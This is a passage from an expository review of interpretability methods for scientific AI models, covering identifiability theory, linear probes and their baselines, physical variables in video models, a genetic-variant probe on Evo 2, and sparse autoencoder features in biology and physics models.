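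Other training tasks have similar guarantees under their own assumptions. For classifiers, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves linear recovery of the hidden variables, but only of the part that affects the labels, and only if the true label probabilities have the softmax form that the classifier uses. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) shows that a network trained to predict representations recovers the hidden variables up to an affine map if the prediction errors are Gaussian, the predictor covers the latent space and training reaches the optimum. The Gaussian assumption rules out nonlinear distortions because they would make the errors non-Gaussian. However, a network trained only on representations can predict perfectly by mapping every input to the same vector, which discards all information about the input.

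Most readouts use intermediate layers, which these theorems don't reach. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a weaker result for them. If the network's outputs are identifiable, two trained networks have the same intermediate representations up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

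Here c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model, and L measures how far the remaining layers stretch or shrink distances. If those layers preserve distances, L is 0 and the match is exact. The team acknowledge that the condition on L is hard to test. They also compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After they applied the best linear map between the runs, the average mismatch was still 13% of the diameter of the representation space, compared with 22% when they allowed only reordering.

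Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation, and structural identifiability means that the representation matches the variables that generated the data. Structural identifiability requires assumptions about the world. Their theorem assumes that the generating variables are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process turning them into data nearly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. A white square sliding across a black background satisfies the distance condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels.

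They tried the recipe on OpenPhenom, a model of cell microscopy images, by applying ICA to its representations. They then tested how well a classifier could tell genetically perturbed cells from controls on plates left out of its training. For the gene MTOR, the score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.690 before ICA, 0.705 after it, and 0.679 after a random rotation. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so ICA's axes were somewhat better suited to a classifier that examines one number at a time. The gain is encouraging but small, and it doesn't establish that each axis is a separate biological factor.

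### Early successes in physics

Some early networks recovered physical variables with none of these theorems behind them. Wetzel (2017), in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, used the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Below a critical temperature of about 2.27 (in the model's units), most spins point the same way. The standard measure of this order is the magnetization, the average of the N spins:

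M = (1/N) Σ sᵢ

Wetzel simulated 50,000 grids of 28 by 28 spins at various temperatures and used them to train a variational autoencoder with a single latent variable. This variable rose and fell almost linearly with the magnetization, although the network was given neither the temperature nor the formula for magnetization.

Wetzel's autoencoder had only one latent variable, so no rotation was possible. The magnetization was also easy to find, because it is a plain average and was by far the largest source of variation between grids. Principal component analysis, which looks for the linear combination with the greatest variance, did slightly better than the autoencoder. Even so, Wetzel set the scale by matching the latent variable to the known magnetization at zero temperature. In a second system, where the spins are arrows in a plane, the network had two latent variables, which could be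 rotated. Wetzel compared only the length of the latent vector with the length of the magnetization, and a rotation doesn't change lengths. Physicists still use the technique to locate phase transitions, for example in *Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Learning Applied to the Majority Vote Model* (2025).

SciNet, a neural network that Iten, Metger and colleagues described in *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (2020), predicted where the Sun and Mars would appear in the sky as seen from Earth. It compressed simulated observations into two numbers, which could change only by a constant amount at each time step. The apparent angle of Mars can't meet this condition, because Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards. The angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun can meet it if the orbits are circular, and so can any linear combination of them. SciNet learned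 such linear combinations. The restriction therefore excluded the geocentric description but didn't determine which combinations of the heliocentric angles the network would learn.

### Learned Hamiltonian systems

Current work builds more physics into the latent variables. In Hamiltonian mechanics, coordinates q and momenta p determine an energy H, and the energy determines the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

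Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems*, train a generative model whose latent state follows Hamilton's equations, with optional terms for friction and outside forces. A decoder turns the state into particle positions or video frames. The model starts with ten coordinate–momentum pairs, more than any test system needs, and training penalizes |∂H/∂qᵢ| to reduce the energy's dependence on unnecessary coordinates.

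Yang and colleagues counted the coordinates in use as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in q. The count matched the expected number of degrees of freedom in all 11 settings. It was one for real videos of a single pendulum and two for a double pendulum. This match depended on the built-in assumptions. For two bodies in orbit, where the expected count is one, the measured count rose to three without the penalty and to seven without the part of the network that chooses the starting state. The count also depends on the cut-off, and one above 95% can make it too high.

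The number of coordinates is better established than their identity. Yang and colleagues varied one principal direction at a time and decoded the results. For the double pendulum, the two directions corresponded to the two angles, and for the orbiting bodies, the single direction corresponded to their separation. But Hamilton's equations keep their form under many changes of variables, such as replacing q with p and p with −q, so a latent coordinate that obeys them isn't necessarily a position. The axes depend partly on the penalty, the decoder and the choice of principal components, and the researchers could recognize the angles and the separation because they already knew the mechanics.

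### When separately trained models agree

Several models can arrive at the same representation without having found the true one. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, mainly by checking whether two models place the same structures close together. On materials like those in the training data, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. The team read this as a sign of convergence on a common representation of physical reality. In an earlier abstract for the paper, covering 49 models, they described the agreement between models with different input types as modest for molecules and materials.

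Their other results make the agreement harder to interpret, because they show that models can also agree when they fail in the same way. On familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture and different data. On larger molecules, far from what most of the models had seen, nearly all of them predicted poorly, and their representations grouped by architecture. Yet by global measures, these representations were more alike than those for familiar materials, because the models had lost the same information.

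Identifiability theory predicts much of this. Models trained on the same task and data should agree up to a simple map whether or not their common representation matches the world, so they can have the statistical property without the structural one. Shared errors in the data would also make models agree. Many of these models were trained on energies from density functional theory, an approximate quantum calculation, so they could converge on its errors.

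Disagreement between models' representations is no more conclusive than agreement. MACE-OFF, which was trained on a different set of molecules, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations aligned only weakly with those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it is too specialized, and a rival model did substantially better on a broader set of molecules. That result comes from a comparison with reference energies, so it is evidence about accuracy that the similarity scores alone could not provide.

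## Decoding a known quantity with a probe

Researchers can train a probe on examples with known values to search for a quantity in whatever coordinates the network uses. But the probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the model learned, so its score means little without comparisons.

### The procedure

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three video diffusion models for speed, direction, momentum and gravity. Their experiment follows the usual steps:

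1. Obtain examples with known values. A physics simulator rendered 200 short videos for each of three scenes (a rolling ball, colliding balls and a thrown ball) and supplied the true values.
2. Freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change, and run the examples through it. The team added noise to each video and recorded the model's vectors during a single denoising step.
3. Choose a layer and a way of pooling. Each layer has one vector for every small patch of the video. The team averaged these vectors, either over the whole picture or only over the patches around the ball.
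4. Fit a linear map from the pooled vector h to the known value y.
5. Test the map on groups of examples that played no part in the fitting.

The fourth step usually means ridge regression, which picks the weights w and offset b that minimize

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ |w|²

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with more weights than examples could fit its training data perfectly and still predict poorly on new examples.

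Freezing the model matters because further training could create the knowledge the experimenter is looking for. Further training could also damage that knowledge, as *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues for models of fluids and orbits.

The choice of which vectors to average can decide how well a probe works. In Kneifl and colleagues' models, the patches around the ball made up 1–2% of the total, yet their average gave better readings than the average of all patches. Averaging over time is riskier because it can erase the direction of motion. A clip of a ball rolling left and the same clip played backwards contain the same frames, so their raw frames have the same average. But a transformer passes information between frames, so the averages of its later vectors can still differ between the two clips.

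The test should hold out whole groups because examples within a group resemble each other. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a probe trained on one can do well on the next by identifying the video. Kneifl and colleagues therefore kept all frames of a video on the same side of the split. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) studied models that turn a sentence into human movement, and held out whole prompts because identifying a prompt such as "a person jumps" can predict much about the motion. Balcells and colleagues fitted their belief-state probes on 1,000 random positions and tested them on 4,000 others. Their test is less strict because positions with the same recent letters can fall on both sides of the split.

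Even held-out groups share whatever is common to the whole dataset. To test whether their probes depended on these shared features, Kneifl and colleagues applied them to new scenes, for instance with a soda can in place of the ball or a different camera angle. They kept each probe's direction and refitted only its scale and offset, using ten videos. The median R² (defined below) fell from about 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX. For Open-Sora it fell from 0.84 to 0.30, so its good score within one scene did not predict how well its probes would transfer. Probes for momentum transferred poorly. In these scenes a ball's mass depends on its size, so a momentum probe can rely on the ball's appearance.

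### Skill, and what the input already provides

The usual score compares the probe's error with the error of a trivial guess:

skill = 1 − (probe's error) / (trivial guess's error)

If the error is the mean squared error and the trivial guess is the average value for every example, the trivial error equals the variance of the quantity. The skill is then the same as R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

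Here ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that does no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0. The score can be negative on held-out data. When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the true values across videos and refitted every probe, the mean R² was −0.056.

Suppose that speed has a variance of 4 across a set of videos, and that a probe on a model's representation has an error of 0.8. Its skill is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.80. If the same kind of probe on the raw input has an error of 1.0, its skill is 0.75. Training has then added 0.05 to the skill, and perhaps less, since an untrained network of the same design might already provide part of the gain. The network has also reduced the error by 20%, from 1.0 to 0.8. Both descriptions are correct, so it is best to report both errors.

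A high R² can also come from variation nobody meant to study. Ghorbani probed a motion model for the downward acceleration of bodies in the air and got an R² of 0.82. But in about three quarters of the frames, the body hovered just above the floor, a common fault of such models, and barely fell. The probe could score well just by distinguishing hovering from falling. On a separate set of jumps, a linear probe for the acceleration of bodies that were actually falling reached an R² of only 0.37.

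The size of the dataset can change whether a probe beats a direct calculation. In Ghorbani's pilot study, which used 64 prompts, computing a person's balance directly from the model's current estimate of the motion worked better than the best probe on the model's layers. The probe had 512 weights to fit, and it overtook the direct calculation only once the number of training prompts reached somewhere between 52 and 100.

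### How powerful should a probe be?

A flexible probe can score well by memorizing labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for language models. Alongside a real task, such as naming each word's part of speech, they set a control task in which every distinct word gets a fixed random label. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. If two probes both score 97% on the real task, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 92%, the first probe's result is better evidence about the representation.

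Kneifl and colleagues used a similar control, shuffling the true values across videos, but it checks for leaks between training and test data rather than measuring how much the probe can memorize. They tested the probe on videos it had never seen, where memorized values are useless, so a good score would have revealed a leak.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favor weak probes because a strong one may compute the quantity itself. For example, a nonlinear probe given the ball's position in each frame could work out the acceleration, so its success would be little evidence that the model had computed it. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the best-performing probe, because a weak probe underestimates the information present.

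The choice of probe can change the conclusion. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, linear probes on the V-JEPA family of video models scored 43–48%, small neural networks 72–88%, and probes that can compare moments in time above 93%. We can't tell from these scores alone how much of the physics was in the model and how much the stronger probes computed. Running the same probes on the raw input helps separate the two, because it gives a baseline that includes whatever the probes can compute without the model.

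Linear probes can also miss a quantity that a model represents perfectly, if the model encodes it along a curve. Suppose a network represents a direction of motion θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, so that all directions lie on a circle. If directions are evenly spread and the probe has to predict the angle itself, from −180 to 180 degrees, the best linear map reaches an R² of only 0.61 (exactly 6/π²), because the angle jumps at ±180 degrees while the position on the circle changes smoothly. A probe that predicts cos θ and sin θ separately reaches 1. Predicting the right form of the quantity therefore solves the problem, but for an unfamiliar quantity that form may not be obvious.

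A linear probe can decode a quantity well even when that quantity is not a main axis of the representation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation with two hidden variables and could decode both almost perfectly from a random, untrained network about 100 units wide. They also reversed the regression, predicting the representation from the variables. In wide networks, the variables explained about 20% of the variance in the random network and 99% in one trained, with a penalty on large weights, to recover them. The reversed test is also linear, so a representation that encodes the variables faithfully but nonlinearly scores low on it too.

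### Physical variables in video encoders

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map of where physical quantities become readable. It covers two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of a video, as pixels or as representations, but don't generate new videos.

The team first fitted probes to separate possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, then rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated what the network represents.

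To find out which quantities lie behind this, the team simulated 392 videos of a single ball moving in a straight line, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and another 280 videos of the ball accelerating. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the early layers. Direction became reliably readable only a third of the way through the layers, at the same depth as the possible–impossible distinction. Before that depth, information about direction was spread across the image patches and no single patch had enough to read direction from, whereas many did afterwards.

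Direction of motion has the kind of circular code described above. Individual units respond most strongly to one preferred direction, their response falls off like a cosine away from it, and the preferred directions cover the full circle. The code is highly redundant. The researchers fitted a probe for direction, removed the information it used from the representation, and fitted another probe to the remainder. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the score fell to chance. Changing the representation along a single probe direction barely altered the decoded direction of motion, while changing it along all the probe directions together brought the error below half a degree.

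Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders do not work like a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores a short list of variables for each object and reuses them for every calculation. They give five reasons:

- Acceleration is readable as early as velocity, so the network does not seem to derive one from the other.
- The encoders separate speed from direction and do not store horizontal and vertical velocity.
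- The probes for direction and for impossible events use almost unrelated parts of the representation, with no more overlap than random choices would give.
- Direction takes up dozens of dimensions and not one or two.
- Information about direction spreads across the picture and does not stay in a slot for each object.

The last two observations are hard to reconcile with a compact list of variables. The argument from acceleration is weaker. In the accelerating videos the ball always started from rest, so its average speed was proportional to its acceleration, and a probe for one could have read the other. The lack of overlap also doesn't rule out reuse. An impossible event may involve a sudden reversal, and a network could detect that by applying a nonlinear calculation to direction and storing the result elsewhere. The two abilities do rely on some of the same processing. When the team blocked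 attention between nearby patches in the layers a third of the way through the network, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while the recognition of objects in still images hardly changed.

The depth pattern may not hold for all models. Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 showed no reliable transition. In a 12-layer video model, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found 70.1% accuracy at the best layer and 69.8% at the first, a difference well within the variation between test groups.

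### Video diffusion models and a disputed baseline

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that do generate video contain similar information. To obtain internal states for an existing video, they ran the generation process backwards, from the video to noise. Linear probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model correctly classified 81% of single videos as possible or impossible, averaged over two benchmarks, compared with 71% for the large version of V-JEPA 2. When the reversal used 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, even though the video rebuilt from the noise still looked faithful.

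A diffusion model of this kind receives a compressed video from a separate autoencoder. Linear probes on the compressed video scored 50%, which is chance level, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the diffusion model itself constructs the signal.

Strictly speaking, this can't be right, because the model computes its internal states from the compressed video, the prompt and noise, and processing can't add information that these inputs lack. Ghorbani therefore looked for the signal in the input, using the IntPhys benchmark. Averaging the compressed video over all frames again gave chance accuracy, but averaging loses most of the change that occurs when an object vanishes. Ghorbani then divided the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and measured the absolute size of the change in each cell from one frame to the next. A linear probe on these sizes identified the impossible video in 78% of matched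 pairs. Linear readouts that didn't use the absolute value all scored between 50% and 55%.

So the input contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. The transformer probably still makes plausibility easier to read. Judging single videos is harder than comparing pairs, and Ghorbani's best readout of the input reached only 62% on single videos.

Esmati and colleagues also decoded a simulated ball's launch position, with an R² of at least 0.99, and its launch speed, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99 depending on the model. They compared these scores with those of other video models. A baseline probe trained on the raw input would be more informative, especially for launch position, which is visible at the start of the clip.

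Kneifl and colleagues included such a baseline, pooled over the same patches as the model's vectors. For rolling speed, the model's advantage shrank as the input became less noisy. For gravity, the model's R² stayed 0.40 to 0.69 above the baseline even with the cleanest input. But because gravity is constant during a clip, they averaged both the vectors and the raw input over time, which harms the raw input far more because the vectors already combine several frames. The result is good evidence that the network combines frames and stores the outcome near the ball, but it doesn't show that a simple calculation on the ordered frames would have failed.

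A related claim is that the internal layers of diffusion models contain physics missing from their output. The motion models that Ghorbani studied compute an estimate of the finished motion at every step. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.84, against 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate. When Ghorbani allowed nonlinear probes and tuned those on the layer and the estimate equally, the estimate reached 0.89 and the layer 0.86, and adding the layer to the estimate did not improve the prediction. The procedure was sensitive enough to detect an artificial signal worth only 0.005 in R² that Ghorbani planted in the layer.

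The one exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls, for which adding a layer raised the R² from 0.35 to 0.43 at that early stage. This advantage faded as generation continued.

### Reading changes instead of states

One way to remove a confounder is to compare two inputs that share it. *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (Buehler, 2026) applied this method to Gemma 4, a language model from Google. The model's representations of 72 prompts grouped by physical mechanism, but numerical comparison explained the grouping as well as physics did.

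Buehler then used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the direction of the physical input, such as a rising or a falling load, and subtracted one representation from the other:

Δh = h(input rises) − h(input falls)

Subtraction cancels everything the two prompts have in common. The change Δh correctly indicated whether the output should rise or fall for 39 of 40 physical laws. Subtraction cannot remove properties that reverse along with the input, including the words "rises" and "falls", so Buehler also ran controls based on wording, which scored near chance. The test uses the laws themselves as reference values, so it shows how the model represents known physics but does not test whether a particular material obeys the law.

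### A probe whose labels come from the clinic

*Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes Goodfire's probe for disease-causing variants, which also uses a difference, in this case between Evo 2's vectors for the normal DNA and its vectors for the same stretch with the variant. The probe uses the covariance of the vectors' entries instead of averaging over positions, and so preserves information about which features occur together.

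On 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random disease-causing variant above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On short insertions and deletions, which its training data did not include, the probe reached 0.991.

The labels in ClinVar are judgements by laboratories and expert panels, not true values from a simulator. These experts weigh evidence such as how common a variant is, whether it accompanies the disease in families, what laboratory tests show and what prediction software suggests. A high score therefore shows that the probe reproduces those judgements for variants that experts were able to classify. This is useful because a probe can process millions of variants, which is more than a panel can review.

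The labels are weaker evidence that the probe is right where the experts might be wrong. If a panel relied partly on how little a stretch of DNA differs between species, and Evo 2 learned the same pattern from genomes, treating their agreement as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. Predictions would help most for the roughly 2 million ClinVar variants that have no firm classification. These are probably harder to classify than the others, so the 0.997 score may not hold for them.

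The AUROC also needs a baseline, because some kinds of variant, such as those that cut a protein short, are much more often harmful than others. If 80% of disease-causing variants and 5% of harmless ones were of one such kind, a score based only on whether a variant is of that kind, with ties counted as half, would have an AUROC of 0.80 × 0.95 + ½ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95), or 0.875. Goodfire reports that its probe also outperforms other methods within individual categories of variant, which is more persuasive than the overall figure.

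Variants in the same gene raise the problem of groups again, because a probe could learn which genes tend to have harmful variants. Goodfire's announcement doesn't describe how it separated training from test variants. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by ching-goodfire, tested a different probe, on a protein model, with 12,565 ClinVar variants that shared no protein or family of related proteins with the training set. Its lower score doesn't measure the effect of the stricter split, since the model and the mix of variants also differ.

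A label of "disease-causing" cannot validate an explanation of how a variant does harm. Goodfire fitted further probes for known biological annotations, such as the sites where cells cut and join RNA, and measured how much each variant shifts the probes' readings. A language model used the results to write explanations. For 154 well-reviewed variants, an AI judge scored these explanations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes' readings. Goodfire describes the explanations as hypotheses that need expert review.

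Laboratory experiments offer a more independent check because their measurements don't depend on earlier clinical judgements. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many changes to one gene and measure the effect of each. Goodfire reports that its disease probe transfers to such data for four genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2, which are linked to breast cancer. These experiments measure how well a protein works, not whether a person falls ill, and the four genes are among the most studied in medicine. Still, agreement with the measurements is better evidence that the probe has picked up something about biology.

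## Finding quantities without labels, with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a quantity that someone has already named and labelled. Many researchers look for structure that nobody specified by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training it takes no labels, but researchers use them afterwards to try to work out what each direction stands for.

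### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps cause little interference as long as each input contains only a few of the concepts.

Given a representation x, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(Wₑ x + bₑ)
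x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder, which produces the sparse code f, the strength of each of the m features on this input. In the simplest version, σ sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x by adding up the learned directions dⱼ, each weighted by its feature's strength. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as x has entries.

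Many different dictionaries could rebuild x well, so training needs a rule that favours codes with few active features. The older rule, the L1 penalty, adds the strengths to the reconstruction error:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active features instead of using a penalty. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

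The sparsity rule can determine which axes to use, a choice that independent Gaussian variables leave open. Suppose two concepts lie along the axes of a plane, and an input contains only the first, at strength 3. With the correct axes, the dictionary's penalty is 3λ. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs both its directions at strength 2.12, which raises the penalty to 4.24λ, so training favours the correct axes. But if the two concepts nearly always occur together at strength 3, the penalty is 6λ with the correct axes and only 4.24λ with a single diagonal direction, so training favours merging the concepts.

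The method therefore works best for concepts that are rare and often occur separately, such as the boundary of a gene. It is less suited to quantities like temperature or distance, which have a value in every input. A dictionary can represent such a quantity only with a feature that is almost always active, or with several features that each cover part of the range.

### How a feature gets a name

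Training gives the features numbers, not names. To name them, researchers compare their activity with existing annotations. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues used a procedure they call contrastive feature search. In its basic form, it gives each feature a score for a concept such as "codes for protein":

score = (average strength where the concept applies) − (average strength elsewhere)

The blog post *contrastive feature search* explains why the subtraction matters. If all the protein-coding examples come from the bacterium *E. coli*, the strongest features in them may simply indicate bacterial DNA. The subtraction removes these features if the comparison examples are non-coding DNA from *E. coli*, because the features are also strong there.

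The next step is to check how well the best candidates match the annotation. A common score is F1, which combines precision (how often the concept applies where the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active where the concept applies). The check should use new data because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any annotation by chance.

Even a good match shows only that a feature tends to be active where an annotation applies. This is weaker than a measurement, which needs an outside scale and a known error that yes-or-no annotations can't supply. If a feature has strength 2 on one gene and 4 on another, the procedure doesn't show what the second gene has twice as much of.

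### Features in Evo 2

*Interpreting Evo 2* describes how Goodfire trained BatchTopK autoencoders on several layers of the model and focused on layer 26 of 32, which had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. The training data were representations of 1 billion DNA letters, half from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, and half from eukaryotes, such as plants and animals.

Brixi and colleagues found features that were active on

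- exons, introns and the boundaries between them;
- short motifs near human genes that resemble known binding sites of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off;
- DNA that codes for particular shapes in proteins, such as helices and sheets;
- prophages, which are virus genomes inserted into bacterial DNA.

Another feature activated just after mutations that shift a gene's reading frame or end its protein early. The exon and intron features also marked genes in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. However, mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals.

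The prophage feature's name is too simple, because the feature was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It remained active when the researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences. They took this as evidence that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not just memorized viral sequences. It also means that the feature can respond to a sequence's surroundings when the sequence itself is not viral. The 2025 preprint stated that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". The version in *Nature*, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), refers more cautiously to "representations associated with biological features".

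*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the same feature as a prophage detector on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost exclusively in prophages, but in others it had a noisy background or was active in the wrong places. After the team filtered the signal, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained with labels on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored about 0.79. The feature's score is good for a single feature found without labels. But it can't serve as a measuring instrument, because its background varies between genomes and the same activation strength can mean different things in different species.

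The annotations were imperfect too. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that the models they tested had flagged outside the known prophages, and judged 22 to be likely prophages missing from the reference list.

A small outside test suggests that many of the features mainly reflect ancestry. CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) tests Goodfire's dictionary of 32,768 features on 1,500 pieces of DNA, each 200 letters long, from three plants and two mammals. A classifier using the features separated every plant from every mammal perfectly (AUROC 1). It was much less consistent at telling promoters, the stretches just before genes, from the genes themselves, with an AUROC of 0.889 in thale cress, 0.636 in rice, 0.545 in humans and 0.500, which is chance, in mice. Longer sequences might do better, since pieces this short give Evo 2 little context,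 and there were only 100 of each kind per species. Still, more than 4,800 features differed strongly between any plant and any mammal, so anyone searching for features across mixed species could easily mistake ancestry for function.

### An atlas of two cell models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on every layer of two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT. Both models take in the activity of a cell's genes, Geneformer as a ranking and scGPT as measured values. Each autoencoder used k = 32 and had four times as many features as its layer has dimensions.

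This produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. The Geneformer count mostly reflects the size of the dictionaries. Eighteen layers with 4,608 features each make 82,944, and all but 419 of these were active at least once on held-out data. Kendiukhov treats the count as the number of biological concepts that Geneformer represents, but a larger dictionary could have produced a larger count. Kendiukhov also counted each layer separately, so features from different layers may overlap in meaning.

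To name the features, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than expected by chance. For example, if a pathway contains 5% of all genes, one of the 20 should belong to it by chance, and five or more would belong only about once in 400 tries. Kendiukhov tested each feature against many gene sets and corrected for the number of tests. Depending on the layer, 45–59% of Geneformer's features and 29–34% of scGPT's matched at least one set. These included features for cell division, DNA repair and protein quality control.

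These matches show that the features group genes that work together. They leave open whether the model represents which genes control which. Kendiukhov tested this on Geneformer with data from CRISPRi, a technique that turns down one chosen gene in living cells:

1. Choose 48 transcription factors whose target genes appear in TRRUST, a database of known regulation.
2. For each factor, run 20 cells in which it was turned down through Geneformer, and compute the features at layer 11.
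3. Find the features whose strength differs clearly from that in untreated cells.
4. Test whether the top genes of those features include more of the factor's known targets than chance would allow.

Of the 100 genes turned down (the 48 factors and 52 others), 92 changed at least one feature. But the responding features matched the factor's targets for only 3 of the 48 factors, or 6.2%, which is below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

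One possible reason was that the autoencoder had been trained on a single line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov retrained it on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells, and the number of factors that passed rose from three to five. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. However, none of the original three factors was among the five, so there is little reason to trust even these few successes.

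The test's limited sensitivity also partly explains the low rate. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each gene, which gives about 50 top genes in which to look for targets. TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets, and 20 cells is a small sample. Running the same test on simulated cells with a known control network would show how often it succeeds when a model has learned the network. Without that figure, 6.2% is good evidence that these features can't serve as a map of gene control, but weaker evidence that Geneformer contains no such map. Still, the absence of a map would not be surprising, since a model can predict undisturbed cells well without representing control.

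### Two physics models

In physics, researchers can compare features with a simulation whose settings they know. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, studied Walrus, a model from the research group Polymathic that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials evolve. They trained an autoencoder on one layer and got more than 20,000 features, too many to inspect by hand. To choose among them, they used enstrophy, which measures how much a fluid swirls. For a flat flow with velocities u and v in the x and y directions, it is commonly defined as

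enstrophy = ½ ∫ (∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y)² dx dy

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald chose a simple test, shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds, and simulated it with several settings. Some groups of features played similar roles across settings, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond cleanly to the standard ways physicists break down a flow. Walrus's predictions also differed systematically from the simulation, with structures in the flow too spread out or too concentrated in some conditions. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald traced part of this to changes in which features were active. They note that the limits of autoencoders and the choice of a single layer could explain some of the disorder in the features.

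Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, had more success. Their model, PolarBERT, analyses simulated data from IceCube, a telescope made of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. A neutrino that interacts in or near the ice can produce a flash, and PolarBERT summarizes the resulting light pulses in 256 numbers. Its final stage, the direction head, uses this summary to estimate where the neutrino came from. The team trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on these summaries, with 1,024 features, of which 16 were active in an average event. It reproduced the summaries almost perfectly. Replacing a summary with its reconstruction changed the estimated direction by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the average summary was used instead.

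The team's checks were much stricter than a search for matches. They looked for candidate features in one set of events and tested them on another. They then compared only events that were alike in five other respects, including the number of pulses, the total light and the true direction. This removes candidates that merely follow a confounder. Four features passed, one of them from a separate autoencoder on an early layer:

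| Feature is active on | AUROC on new events | AUROC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Bright events with little noise | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Events with little noise (second feature) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Events made up mostly of isolated, noise-prone pulses | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Events at a certain depth in the detector (layer 2) | 0.986 | 0.984 |

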